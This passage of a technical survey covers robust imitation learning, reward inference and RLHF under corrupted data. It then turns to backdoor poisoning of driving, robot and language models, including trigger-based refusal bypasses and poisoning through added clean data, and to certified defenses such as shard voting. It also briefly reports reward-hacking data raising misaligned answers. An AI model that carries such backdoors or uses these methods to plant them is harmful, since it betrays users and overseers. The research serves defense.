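RIL-Co's theorem still applies in principle, because 90% of the demonstrations are good. But if the pseudo-labels are random, the classifier keeps rewarding the learner for driving on at the crossing, which is the wrong action. Driving on occurs in 10% of the recorded runs, but the learner reaches the crossing in only about 6% of its own runs, so even if it drove on every time, the behavior would still be more common in the demonstrations.

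Maximum-entropy weighting does worst. It has to drop 100 demonstrations, and dropping only the 50 honest runs that stop at the crossing removes all disagreement there. It can then lower the loss further by dropping the 50 other runs that are hardest to predict. Dropping the 100 planted runs would also remove the disagreement, but it would use up all 100 removals. The method therefore keeps every planted run and discards every recording of the right action.

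How well Weighted BC works depends on what the trusted set contains. With 20 trusted demonstrations, there is a 32% chance that none includes the crossing. The discriminator may then learn only that crossings are too common in the main dataset and give less weight to both honest and planted ones. In that case, the learner still drives on 67% of the time. With 200 trusted demonstrations, about 11 show a stop at the crossing. A good discriminator can then find the planted runs, but a policy trained on the trusted set alone would also have examples of how to handle the crossing.

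The 1,000 demonstrations fit an expert who never stops and 50 planted runs equally well, so no method could be sure of the right answer from them alone. Random guessing would be wrong half the time, which is still better than Noisy BC or maximum-entropy weighting would do here.

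## Inferring a reward when part of the behavior is corrupted

A learner that infers a reward can also spot bad data by checking whether an action makes sense given what the other drivers seem to want. But a planner applies the inferred reward everywhere, so a few bad recordings can also change behavior in situations that don't appear in them.

Suppose drivers at β = 1 choose between a good action and a swerve, and swerve once in 10,000 visits. The inferred difference in reward is 9.2 units. If planted pairs raise the swerve's share of the recordings to 1%, the inferred difference falls to 4.6. A planner that optimizes this reward still won't swerve when it gains nothing by it, whereas a cloned policy would swerve on 1% of visits. However, the planner will now swerve to save time worth six units of reward, which it would not do under the clean expert's reward.

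### A reliability for every action

Zheng and colleagues built robust Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning on their noise model, in which each recorded action has its own reliability β = exp(−γ²) and γ has a Laplace prior. The reliability also works as a weight, because an action with β near 0 is about equally probable under every reward function and hardly affects the reward estimate.

The method depends on the long tails of the Laplace distribution. If the Laplace density falls off as exp(−1.5 · |γ|), a reliability of 2% (γ = 2) is almost 60 times as plausible as under a Gaussian with the same height at zero. Under the Gaussian, the estimated reliability of a wildly wrong action therefore stays too high, and the action continues to influence the inferred reward. Near γ = 0, the Laplace prior penalizes lost reliability more than the Gaussian does, for example at a reliability of 91%,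 so it pushes ordinary actions toward full reliability.

The learner knows neither the rewards nor the reliabilities, so it estimates them in turn:

1. Start with a guess at the rewards.
2. Hold the rewards fixed and estimate the reliability of each action. Actions that look foolish under the current rewards get a low value.
3. Hold the reliabilities fixed and re-estimate the rewards, so that the reliable actions look close to optimal.
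4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the rewards stop changing.

Step 2 has no exact solution, so Zheng and colleagues rewrite the Laplace prior as a mixture of Gaussians of different widths and approximate the answer by sampling. This usually took fewer than 80 samples and ten rounds per action. Step 3 takes a random walk through possible reward functions and averages the ones it visits.

The first reward estimate comes from contaminated data. If it favors the bad actions, step 2 will mark the good ones as unreliable, much as Noisy BC can reinforce its own early errors.

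In grid-world tests, 10% of the trajectories had reliabilities averaging 0.1, and the rest averaged 0.9. The method recovered the rewards more accurately than the same method with a Gaussian prior or a version without reliabilities, and it was better at identifying the noisy trajectories. These tests favored the method because the noise was generated with the formula the method assumes. The tests also used one reliability per trajectory instead of one per action.

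Zheng and colleagues ran a harder test on over 3,000 taxi trips in Shenzhen, covering about 500 road segments. In the training data, 10% of trips were either detours or trips without a passenger, when drivers choose roads differently because they are looking for customers. Nobody knows the true cost of each road, so the researchers measured how well the inferred costs predicted ordinary trips held back for testing. The robust method typically gave the drivers' choices a probability of about 96% and clearly beat both alternatives.

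Hussein and colleagues object that the method handles at most 10% random noise and no structured adversarial behavior. They are right about adversaries, but 10% is the level that Zheng and colleagues tested, not a proven limit, and cruising for customers is structured behavior.

### Why this is no worst-case guarantee

The simplified version with only two reliabilities, 1 and 0, has the same weakness as the noise-corrected log loss. Each wrong action adds at most 7.6 to the loss of the true reward, but ten planted trajectories with 100 wrong actions each can add 7,600. That is enough for a rival reward to have a lower loss even if it gets one action wrong in each of the 990 honest trajectories.

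Giving each trajectory its own reliability helps because the learner can then treat a whole planted run as random. This adds about 304 to the loss, most of it from 100 uniform choices among twenty angles, so the ten planted runs now add 3,040 to the true reward's loss. If a wrong action loses ten units of reward, it adds about ten to the loss. A rival reward can then still have a lower total loss than the true reward if it gets one action wrong in each of 300 honest runs, but not if it does so in all 990.

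The damage still grows with the length of the task, because dismissing a longer run as bad behavior carries a larger penalty. The prior assumes that bad behavior is nearly random, which is false when an attacker plants consistent behavior.

### What the plain average already guarantees

A worst-case guarantee needs a method whose dependence on the data is simple enough to bound, and feature matching is a good candidate. It describes each run by a vector x of d numbers summed over the run's steps, such as the number of hard brakes or the seconds spent near the center of the lane. It assumes that the total reward of a run is w · x for some unknown weight vector w with Euclidean length at most 1. A policy whose runs have average features μ then earns w · μ on average.

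If the learner's average features lie within a distance e of the expert's, their expected rewards differ by at most e, whatever w is. As *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, the learner therefore only has to match the expert's average features and doesn't need to find the true w. *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (2017) estimates the expert's average features by a plain average over the demonstrated trajectories, and *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes the same estimate for both behavioral cloning and inverse reinforcement learning.

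The plain average is fairly robust here. Suppose every run is worth between 0 and 100 points, and an adversary replaces 1% of the demonstrations with other real runs. The average true reward in the dataset changes by at most one point. A learner that matches the average features exactly earns that average reward, so it loses at most one point compared with the expert. This matches the εH loss that no method can avoid.

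The argument fails if the planted data can be arbitrarily extreme. A fabricated log might contain a million hard brakes, and a real crash might lower a run's score by thousands of points when honest runs differ by only a few. With fabricated logs, there may also be no policy that matches the average. The learner then has to use the closest one, which can be wrong in ways that don't appear in the fabricated logs.

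### A robust average in many dimensions

With a single feature, the median of means solves this problem. With many features, one could take a median for each feature separately, but the small errors add up. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, note that for normally distributed data this method's total error can be of order ε · √d.

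Discarding points far from the mean doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose 100 independent features each have a standard deviation of 1. A typical uncorrupted run then lies at a distance of about √100 = 10 from the mean. If an adversary replaces 10% of the runs with points at distance 10, all in the same direction, none of these points is unusually far from the mean, but together they shift it by 1 unit.

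These outliers can be detected because they share a direction, along which the variance is about 9.9 instead of 1. Outliers pointing in random directions would be harder to find, but they would mostly cancel out and do little harm.

This works for any set of outliers. If a fraction ε of the points moves the average by s, those points must lie s/ε away on average in the direction of the shift. They contribute at least ε · (s/ε)² = s²/ε to the variance in that direction. So if the variance exceeds its clean value by at most v in every direction, the outliers can't have moved the average by much more than √(εv).

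The filter in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) relies on this fact, as does the version in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017):

1. Compute the average of the data and the direction in which they vary most.
2. If the variance in that direction is no larger than clean data would explain, return the average.
3. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the center in that direction only, and remove or down-weight the most extreme ones.
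4. Go back to step 1.

Step 3 will remove some honest points, but the analysis shows that it removes more bad points than honest ones. Twenty honest runs in snow can look just like coordinated outliers if they all differ from the rest in the same way.

Diakonikolas and Kane show that methods of this kind have an error of order σ · √ε if the variance of the clean data is at most σ² in every direction. This bound doesn't contain d, and it holds when an adversary replaces data points. No method can achieve a better order under this variance assumption alone. The methods need on the order of d/ε data points, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is about 10,000 trajectories for 100 features and 1% corruption.

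### From the robust average to the learner's reward

No published method appears to combine feature matching with such a robust average. The maximum-entropy method of Hussein and colleagues comes close, since it weights demonstrations inside the feature-matching constraint, but it has no worst-case guarantee. The following guarantee is therefore an inference from the two sets of results above:

1. Filter the feature vectors of the whole trajectories. The result lies within e = c · σ · √ε of the expert's true average, for some constant c.
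2. Find the policy whose average features are closest to the filtered average. The expert's own features are within e of it, so the best policy's are too.
3. The learner's features are then within 2e of the expert's.
4. Because rewards are linear and w has length at most 1, regret ≤ 2c · σ · √ε.

If honest runs vary by σ = 2 points, ε is 1% and c is 1, the learner loses at most 0.4 points, however extreme the planted runs are. The task length H affects this bound only through σ, which grows with √H if the steps of a run vary independently and with H if a run goes well or badly as a whole.

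Proven constants are much larger than 1. *Communication-efficient distributed eigenspace estimation with arbitrary node failures* (2022) gives an explicit bound for a closely related filter. For 1,000 trajectories, 1% corruption and a 1% chance of failure, that bound is 6.8σ, which would make the regret bound 27 points. The plain average guarantees a smaller loss unless planted runs can be more than 2,700 points worse than honest ones. In practice, the filter may do far better than its bound.

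Finding the closest policy also requires a simulator or a model of the environment. Because the filter treats each trajectory as one data point, an adversary who edits one step in every trajectory corrupts every data point.

### A slightly wrong model of the human

Feature matching gives a good policy for the environment in which the expert acted. Using the inferred reward elsewhere, such as on different roads, requires the reward itself to be right, and that depends on the assumed model of human choice.

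Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask how accurate the learner's model of the human has to be. The learner picks the reward parameters θ that make the recorded actions most probable under this model. Hong et al. measure the model's error by the KL divergence from the human's true choice probabilities to the model's.

Their negative result holds for any task with continuous actions, any dataset and any assumed model. There is always a possible human whose behavior is arbitrarily close to the model in every state and for every reward, but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The squared error between the two rewards is more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards.

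The construction starts with the recorded data and a reward far from the one the learner infers from it. A hypothetical human with this other reward behaves exactly as the model predicts, except in a tiny interval around each recorded action, where the probability density is as high as the model's formula ever allows. These intervals contain almost no probability, so narrowing them brings the human as close to the model as desired. But a learner who knew about these deviations would treat the recorded actions as evidence for the other reward.

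In their example, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and a θ near 1 means the person prefers high numbers. The learner sees the action 1 and infers that θ is about 1. The person's θ is actually near 0, but a quirk multiplies the density of actions very close to 1 by a billion. If this region is 10⁻¹² wide, the person chooses an action from it less than one time in a thousand.

Their positive result assumes that the log-probability of each action is strongly concave in θ, which means that it curves downward by at least some amount c everywhere. Then

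expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) · KL divergence between human and model

Roughly, the assumption is that once an action becomes less attractive as θ rises, it never becomes more attractive again. Even simple tasks can violate this. Hong and colleagues found a three-by-three grid world where going up is best when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

The published proof has a gap because it drops a term as if it were a KL divergence, which can't be negative. The term is actually an average over different actions and can have either sign. With unlimited data, a shorter argument gives the same bound. The inferred θ fits the data best, so by concavity its average log-likelihood exceeds that of the true θ by at least c/2 times the squared error. No model can fit better than the human's own probabilities, so this difference is at most the KL divergence.

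This version needs concavity only for the learner's model, so the recorded behavior can come from anyone, including a mixture of honest drivers and an attacker. If a share ε of the pairs is planted and the clean expert would take each planted action with probability at least 1/W, the KL divergence is at most ε · log W. For ε = 1% and W = 10,000, this bound is 0.092, so the squared error is at most 0.18/c.

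For careful drivers, c is tiny. In the swerve example, it is about 0.0001, and the bound on the error is 43 units, while the actual error is 4.6. The bound would become infinite if the attacker could plant actions to which the model assigns zero probability.

### Is the bad case too contrived to matter?

Hong and colleagues argue that their negative result is unlikely to matter in practice, because it relies on an imagined human whose quirks occur at exactly the recorded actions. Their experiments support this for natural biases. In grid worlds, they simulated people who underestimate the risk of slipping or care too much about immediate rewards. In a moon-landing game, they simulated people with a wrong idea of the controls and people who were still learning, and also used a policy cloned from ten real players. In all cases, a small error in the human model led to a small error in the inferred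 reward.

The results are better than the theory alone would suggest. For the grid worlds, which have five actions, rewards up to 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, the bound on the KL divergence is 75,000 times the error in the person's beliefs about slipping.

This reply fails against an attacker, who can deliberately produce behavior that would be unlikely to occur by accident. But the theorem doesn't describe a poisoning attack either. A poisoner chooses the data and can't change the humans, whereas in the theorem the data is fixed and the human is chosen afterward. The theorem also puts a quirk at every recorded action, while a poisoner who controls 1% of the recordings must outweigh the other 99%.

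The same mechanism applies to poisoned demonstrations. An action that is extremely improbable under one reward and ordinary under another can dominate the likelihood, and a poisoner can search for such actions. None of the experiments included a poisoner who did this, so the reply is convincing for people who are biased but honest and gives little reassurance about hostile ones. Limiting how low a probability the model can assign to any action, as a reliability variable does, reduces the influence of each planted action.

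### Corrupted comparisons

Instead of demonstrating a task, people can compare two behaviors and choose the better one. Developers of language models use such comparisons in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a reward to people's choices and then trains a policy to earn it. The usual model is that a person prefers behavior 1 with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

where r₁ and r₂ are the total rewards. A corrupted label names the worse behavior as the better one.

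*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) allows for a few corrupted labels. Its method, R³M, adds a correction δ to the reward difference in each comparison, with a penalty of λ · |δ|. A label that contradicts the other data gets a large correction, so it distorts the reward less.

With λ = 0.1, R³M's correction becomes active when the reward of the behavior labeled as better exceeds the other's by less than 2.2 units. If two behaviors differ by five units, the gradient from a flipped label is 148 times as large as that from a correct one in ordinary training, but only 15 times as large with R³M.

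Their theorem covers single-step tasks with a finite number of situations and actions. If s of the n labels are corrupted, each by a bounded amount, then

squared reward error ≤ constant · (s + number of situation-action pairs) / n

The error approaches zero with more data only if the number of corrupted labels, s, grows more slowly than the total number of labels, n, for example from 100 in 10,000 to 1,000 in a million. If the corrupted share stays at 1%, the error levels off above zero.

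However, the theorem doesn't show that the corrections help. It sets the penalty so high that any correction would add more to the penalty than to the likelihood, so every estimated δ is zero. The guarantee therefore holds equally for ordinary training without corrections. The evidence for R³M comes from experiments, where it outperformed standard training on three simulated robots with random, shortsighted and irrational labels, and on dialogue and summarization with a language model. None of these label errors came from an attacker who adapted to the method.

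The theorem avoids a coverage assumption only because it weights the error on each comparison of behaviors by how often that comparison appears in the data. If an attacker flips every label on a rare comparison, the inferred reward can be completely wrong there while the weighted error barely changes, and a policy that relies on that comparison would fail.

### An arbitrary share of bad comparisons

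In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker can inspect the dataset and rewrite any share ε of the comparisons, including the recorded behaviors. They call this Huber contamination, but it is adversarial replacement. Because the behaviors may be fake, their method first runs a filter for directions of unusually large variance. It then looks for the reward and the share 1 − ε of comparisons that together have the highest likelihood. Finally, it chooses a policy using a method for corrupted offline reinforcement learning.

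The guarantee depends on what the clean comparisons cover. Suppose only 150 of 10,000 comparisons reveal how much people dislike hard braking. An attacker with ε = 1% can flip 100 of them and reverse the answer. Mandal and colleagues consider three assumptions, with rewards and transitions that are linear in d known features:

- **Uniform coverage.** The compared behaviors differ by a minimum amount in every direction of feature space, and this minimum must be at least 5ε. The loss is then almost proportional to ε.
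- **Coverage of the target policy.** The comparisons only need to cover the directions that matter for the policy the learner wants to match. The loss is of order ε^(1/4) when ε is small.
- **A bounded coverage ratio.** This is another condition on how well the data cover the average features of the target policy. It allows a faster method, whose loss is of order √ε.

At ε = 1%, these powers of ε are about 0.01, 0.32 and 0.1, but the other factors are large. The bound contains H³ under uniform coverage and H² · d^(3/2) under a bounded coverage ratio. For 100 steps and ten features, with all constants set to 1, these bounds exceed 9,000 and 30,000 points, while a run is worth at most about 316. The bounds show how the loss scales with corruption, but they don't guarantee any policy's performance on a task this long.

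### An adversary with a budget of flips

*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies a learner that chooses its own behavior. In each of K episodes, the learner completes one run, and a person compares it with a fixed reference run. An adversary sees the honest answer and may flip it, up to F times in total. The learner aims for a high average reward over the worst fraction q of its runs, which is the ordinary average when q = 1.

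Before it receives each label, the learner calculates how little it knows about that kind of run. The less it knows, the more the label could change the estimate, and the less weight the label gets. This limits the influence of each flip, so the learner can widen its margin of uncertainty to allow for all F of them. It then picks the policy that looks best under the most favorable reward within that margin. If it knows how the environment works, its total regret is, up to constants and logarithms,

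(d/m) · √(K/q) + d · F / (m · q)

where m is the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward differences into preferences. The formula requires linear rewards, a known upper limit on F and an exact solution to a hard planning problem. It needs no coverage assumption because the learner explores for itself. If the learner also has to estimate the transitions, there is an additional term, and the adversary must leave the transition data alone.

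The table lists the three kinds of guarantee, with constants omitted.

| Work | What the corruptor can do | Guarantee | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bukharin and colleagues | Corrupt s of n labels, each by a bounded amount | Squared reward error of order s/n plus the clean error | None needed, but rare comparisons hardly count |
| Mandal and colleagues | Rewrite any share ε of the comparisons | Loss of order ε, √ε or ε^(1/4), times large factors | Every direction, or those that the target policy needs |
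| Ni and Lai | See each label and flip up to F of K | Regret grows in proportion to F | None needed, the learner explores |

If the adversary flips 1% of the labels, the corruption term is d · 0.01/(m · q) per episode. With ten features, m = 0.2 and q = 1, this is 0.5 on a reward scale that is two points wide. For the worst 20% of runs, the term rises to 2.5 because the adversary can concentrate its flips on the labels that decide which runs count as the worst. This is more than the width of the reward scale, so the bound guarantees nothing for those runs.

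Ni and Lai tested four attacks on a small two-step task, with 20 flipped labels in 6,000 episodes and q = 20%. With known transitions, their method's total regret was 2,603 to 2,700, about half that of a version that allowed for the same number of flips but weighted every label equally. A learner that ignored corruption could have even lower regret, because it kept a narrower margin of uncertainty and explored less. But with 80 flips, the true reward fell outside that margin in every trial.

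## Poisoning of human behavioral data and defenses against it

Most guarantees for robust imitation limit how badly a policy performs on average, but an attacker who plants data may not care about the average. The attacker may instead want a backdoor, which is behavior that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. A driving policy with a backdoor can drive as well as the expert on every trip when the trigger is absent.

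### Why a good guarantee doesn't rule out a backdoor

Suppose ten of the 1,000 driving demonstrations are planted. Each contains a stop sign with a yellow sticker, and the car drives past it without stopping. The rest of each run looks like the expert's, and no honest run contains such a sticker. The guarantees leave room for this attack because:

1. Regret and Hellinger distance are averages over the runs that occur in the ordinary environment.
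2. The attacker picks a trigger that almost never occurs there. Say that a stop sign has a yellow sticker in one run out of 100,000.
3. A policy that departs from the expert only in such runs loses at most 100 points in one run out of 100,000, or 0.001 points on average.
4. Once the car is on the road, the attacker can put stickers on signs. The trigger then appears on every trip along that route, and the guarantee doesn't cover this changed environment.

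A policy that ignores every stop sign with a sticker therefore satisfies any regret bound above 0.001 points, even though an attacker can make it run any stop sign by putting a sticker on it.

Some robust methods even favor the backdoor. When all candidate policies are deterministic, the ρ-estimator picks the one that reproduces the most demonstrations. The clean expert reproduces 990 of the 1,000 demonstrations and a policy with the backdoor reproduces all of them, so the estimator picks the backdoored policy if the policy class contains it. The estimator's guarantee still holds, because that policy never departs from the expert on an ordinary run. The median-of-means objective can't separate the two policies, because they differ on only ten pairs out of 100,000 and nearly every batch gives both the same loss.

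The planted recordings succeed so easily because they make up 100% of the recordings of signs with stickers, far beyond the breakdown point of one half, even though they are only 1% of the dataset. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) derives this effect for image classifiers, showing that triggered examples dominate most easily where clean data are sparse.

A guarantee for every state would cover a sign with a sticker, but the honest recordings don't show what the expert does there. A learner can therefore get such a guarantee only by assuming something about stickers, for example that they don't change what the expert does.

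### Backdoors in cloned policies

Kalra and colleagues measured how well a poisoning attack works in a simulated racing game with five actions. They hid a small patch in some of the camera images in a driving dataset, which was recorded from a trained agent, not a person. They altered only images in which the agent was accelerating and left every recorded action unchanged. The altered images made up 5% of the acceleration images and 2.31% of the dataset.

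Policies trained on these data chose to accelerate in 96% of test images with the patch, compared with 31% without poisoning. Their ordinary driving was almost unaffected, with an average reward of 839, compared with 841 for policies trained on clean data. A less conspicuous patch still gave 80% control. The reward stayed high until the patch was in 70% to 80% of the acceleration images and collapsed when it was in all of them, presumably because the policy then had no examples of accelerating without the patch.

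The trigger's damage depended on when it appeared. At 100 random moments, it lowered the average reward only from 833 to 795, since accelerating on a straight road is mostly harmless. When it appeared while the policy had high confidence in a different action, such as turning in a sharp bend, the average reward fell to −4,732, although results varied a lot between runs. One wrong action in a bend can lead to compounding errors. An evaluation that used only randomly timed triggers would have made the backdoor look almost harmless.

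Filters that flag improbable actions can't detect this kind of poisoning. If a policy accelerates on a straight road with probability 0.99, a recording of that action has a log loss of 0.01 with or without the patch. Noisy BC gives the patched recording nearly full weight, and a model that estimates a reliability for each action rates it as reliable. The evidence is entirely in the images, so a filter would have to detect that the same few pixels recur and always appear with one particular action.

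Later work found similar weaknesses in robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used the starting position of the robot's arm as the trigger, so nothing in the scene looks unusual. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time without affecting normal performance. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) poisoned 1% of the data and made a robot carry out the attacker's task 86.4% of the time, while the robot still succeeded at 95.2% of its normal tasks. However, the attacker in that paper also controls how the model is fine-tuned, which gives them much more power than planting demonstrations alone.

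### A nearly constant number of poisoned documents

Anyone who can publish a web page may be able to plant text that a language model learns to imitate. Earlier studies of such attacks assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that share is a very large amount of text, so the attack seemed to get harder as models grew.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. Larger models got proportionally more clean text, usually about 20 tokens per parameter.

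With 250 poisoned documents in the training text, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. A hundred documents weren't enough to cause this. The table shows how small a share of the training text the 250 documents were.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in the 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
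| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The pattern held for other behaviors and other stages of training. In one experiment, a model learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, even though the poisoned share ranged from 0.1% to 5%. In another, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the result. They point out that fine-tuning data often come from outside contractors, and an attacker could become one.

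All these behaviors are simple, and the study didn't check whether backdoors from pre-training survive realistic safety training. More training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data separately across 161 fine-tuning runs. It again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered rather than their share of the data. No model in these runs learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples.

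Planting data can also be cheap. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, cites an estimate that poisoning 0.01% of a web dataset of 400 million images, or 40,000 images, would cost about $60.

### What a constant count does to a theory of fractions

If ten planted runs among 1,000 are enough to install the sticker backdoor, ten among a million may be enough too. The unavoidable regret, εH, falls from one point to 0.001 points. By that measure the learner is a thousand times safer, but the attacker would have the same control over the car at a sign with a sticker.

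The number of planted recordings should matter because, if only they contain the trigger, a flexible enough policy learns how to react to it from them alone. Whether it learns the reaction depends on how many examples it needs to learn something new, and honest recordings of other situations don't change that number. The argument is less clear for a neural network, which uses the same parameters in every situation, so training on honest data could weaken the backdoor.

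In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) solved a small model of backdoor poisoning exactly. An attacker adds a trigger to a share ε of one class of examples and gives them the wrong label. Accuracy on clean inputs changes only in proportion to ε², so small attacks barely affect it. The trigger strength needed grows with 1/√ε for a linear classifier, but only with 1/ε^(1/4) for a model that learns its own features. If clean data grow twentyfold and the number of poisoned examples stays the same, the trigger must be 4.5 times as strong for the linear classifier and 2.1 times as strong for the feature-learning model. This helps explain why poisoning a small share of the data can be enough, but it doesn't quite predict that the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant as the clean data grow. The model also assumes unlimited data, so the number of examples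 doesn't appear in it.

The poisoned fraction, ε, is still the right quantity for predicting ordinary performance. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted varying fractions of the training text and found that the damage to the models' predictions on clean text grew as a power of that fraction. They didn't test any trigger. An operator can therefore use ε to estimate how well a model will work under ordinary conditions, but needs to know how many recordings one attacker can plant to assess the risk of a trigger.

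### When clean data strengthen the backdoor

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data to poisoned data can make the poisoning work. They instructed a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. They then added 100,000 similar lists that the uninstructed model had written for users with other names or no name. A copy fine-tuned on the combined lists answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

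Training longer on only the poisoned lists didn't have this effect. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, German answers were most common when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and they never appeared when all or none of the lists were poisoned. A minimum number of poisoned lists was still necessary.

Their explanation is that the name and the task always occur together in the poisoned lists, so those lists alone can't separate their effects. Training then links the trait mostly to the task. Clean examples of the same task show that the task isn't responsible, which leaves the name as the explanation for the trait.

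The same could happen with driving data. If every recording of a stop sign has a sticker and shows the car driving on, the learner may learn to ignore all stop signs, which an ordinary test will expose. Adding clean recordings of drivers who stop at signs without stickers teaches it to ignore only the signs with stickers.

The result also undermines the practice of checking each batch of data separately. A supplier's recordings could look harmless in a test but create a backdoor once the learner combines them with other suppliers' data. It is unclear how often this happens in practice. The experiments used small models, and the effect on harmful behavior was modest. Reward-hacking examples raised the rate of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7%. Unrelated clean data weakened the effect instead of causing it.

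### Training on shards and taking a vote

One defense gives a guarantee for individual states, including states with a trigger. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) introduced it for policies in *COPA*, building on an earlier method for classifiers:

1. Split the trajectories into 50 disjoint groups, called shards. A fixed formula assigns each trajectory using only its own content, so a planted trajectory can't move the others.
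2. Train a separate policy on each shard.
3. In every state, let the 50 policies vote, and take the action with the most votes.

Suppose 38 policies vote to brake and 12 vote to drive on. A planted trajectory ends up in a single shard, so it can change at most one vote. Each changed vote takes one from braking and adds one to driving on, which reduces the lead of 26 by two. After 12 changes the vote is 26 to 24, and the car still brakes. A thirteenth change produces a tie. In general, with n₁ votes for the winner and n₂ for the runner-up, the action is safe against

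(n₁ − n₂ − 1) / 2

added trajectories, rounded down. If the rule for breaking ties favors the winner, the 1 drops out.

The vote protects against up to twelve added trajectories. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, because it removes the old one from one shard and may add the new one to another. The vote therefore protects against only six replacements, or ε = 0.6% in a dataset of 1,000 trajectories.

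The argument also covers removing trajectories, which makes it useful when the dataset may already be poisoned. If the vote is 38 to 12 after an attacker has added up to 12 trajectories, training without those trajectories would have led to the same action. The learner doesn't need to know which trajectories are bad or what the trigger looks like. Wu and colleagues developed the method for offline reinforcement learning, but the argument does not depend on rewards, so it also applies to behavioral cloning.

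The certificate guarantees that the planted data didn't change the action, but the action can still be wrong. Splitting 1,000 demonstrations into 50 shards leaves 20 for each policy. If it snows in 1% of the demonstrations, about nine of the 50 policies are trained on any snow, and the other 41 can outvote them. Using more shards lets the vote withstand more planted trajectories but leaves less data for each policy.

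The certificate also holds only if the attacker alters no more than a few trajectories. If someone adds a patch to one image in each of the 1,000 trajectories, every shard contains altered data and the certificate no longer holds.

The certificate, like the attack in Souly and colleagues' experiments, depends on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the dataset. Guaranteeing protection against 250 planted documents requires at least 501 models, even if they all agree. Fewer models might be enough in practice, since 250 documents spread over 50 shards average only five per shard. If a backdoor needs about 250 documents in a shard to work, the attacker would have to plant more than 6,000 to compromise half of the models. But this assumes that the threshold is the same for a model trained on one shard, which the experiments didn't test.

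### From one action to a whole run

A certificate for one action does not cover the whole run. Suppose the 50 policies all agree at 99 of 100 steps but split 26 to 24 at one junction. A single planted trajectory can force a tie there and send the car down another road. The votes the defender checked along the original road then no longer apply, because the policies are voting on new states.

Wu and colleagues deal with this by searching a tree of the actions that an attacker with a given budget could cause at each step. They follow every branch to its end and record the lowest total reward. With two possible actions at each of 20 steps, the tree has about a million branches. The search also requires a deterministic environment, so that each action leads to only one next state.

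They also tried to strengthen the weak steps by adding up votes over the last few states. In one example, six policies split three to three in the current state, so a single changed policy can alter the outcome. Over the last seven states, the total is 36 to 6, which withstands two changed policies. Adding up votes helped in a game where the right action rarely changes from one moment to the next, but often hurt in two faster-changing environments.

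Ghitu and Wicker (2026) face the same difficulty with text in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. A certificate for the tenth word applies only if the first nine are unchanged. They therefore distinguish between guaranteeing that no word changes and guaranteeing that a particular harmful word or phrase doesn't appear. The second guarantee can be much easier to provide.

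Suppose three harmless words get 20, 15 and 14 of 50 votes and a harmful word gets one. An attacker can make a different harmless word win by changing three votes, but would have to change at least 12 just to tie the harmful word for first place.

Ghitu and Wicker used this approach to certify some of an agent's tool calls (commands to other software) against an attacker who modifies up to 0.5% of the dataset. In tests, voting reduced the success rate of actual backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%. The main drawback is that the method is slow, because many models have to run for every word.

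### Adding noise during training

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) avoid the tree search in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They borrow from differential privacy, a technique for preventing a trained model from revealing much about any one person's data. Random noise during training ensures that changing a few trajectories can't change the probability of any training outcome by much. If it changes by at most a factor of e^c, plus a small probability δ, then

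reward after poisoning ≥ e^(−c) · (reward without poisoning − b · δ)

where both rewards are averages and b is the largest possible total reward. The value of c grows with the number of changed trajectories and shrinks with more noise. At c = 0.69, the policy keeps at least half of its reward, ignoring the δ term.

In the Atari game Freeway, this guaranteed at least half of the reward with 7.17% of the trajectories poisoned. Liu, Cullen and colleagues give 0.008% as the comparable figure for COPA, whose tree search could cover only the first 400 of 2,000 steps. The comparison exaggerates the difference because COPA certifies a number of poisoned trajectories, which becomes a smaller percentage as the dataset grows. Their dataset had 976 trajectories, and 0.008% of that is less than a tenth of one trajectory, so COPA's figure must refer to a much larger dataset.

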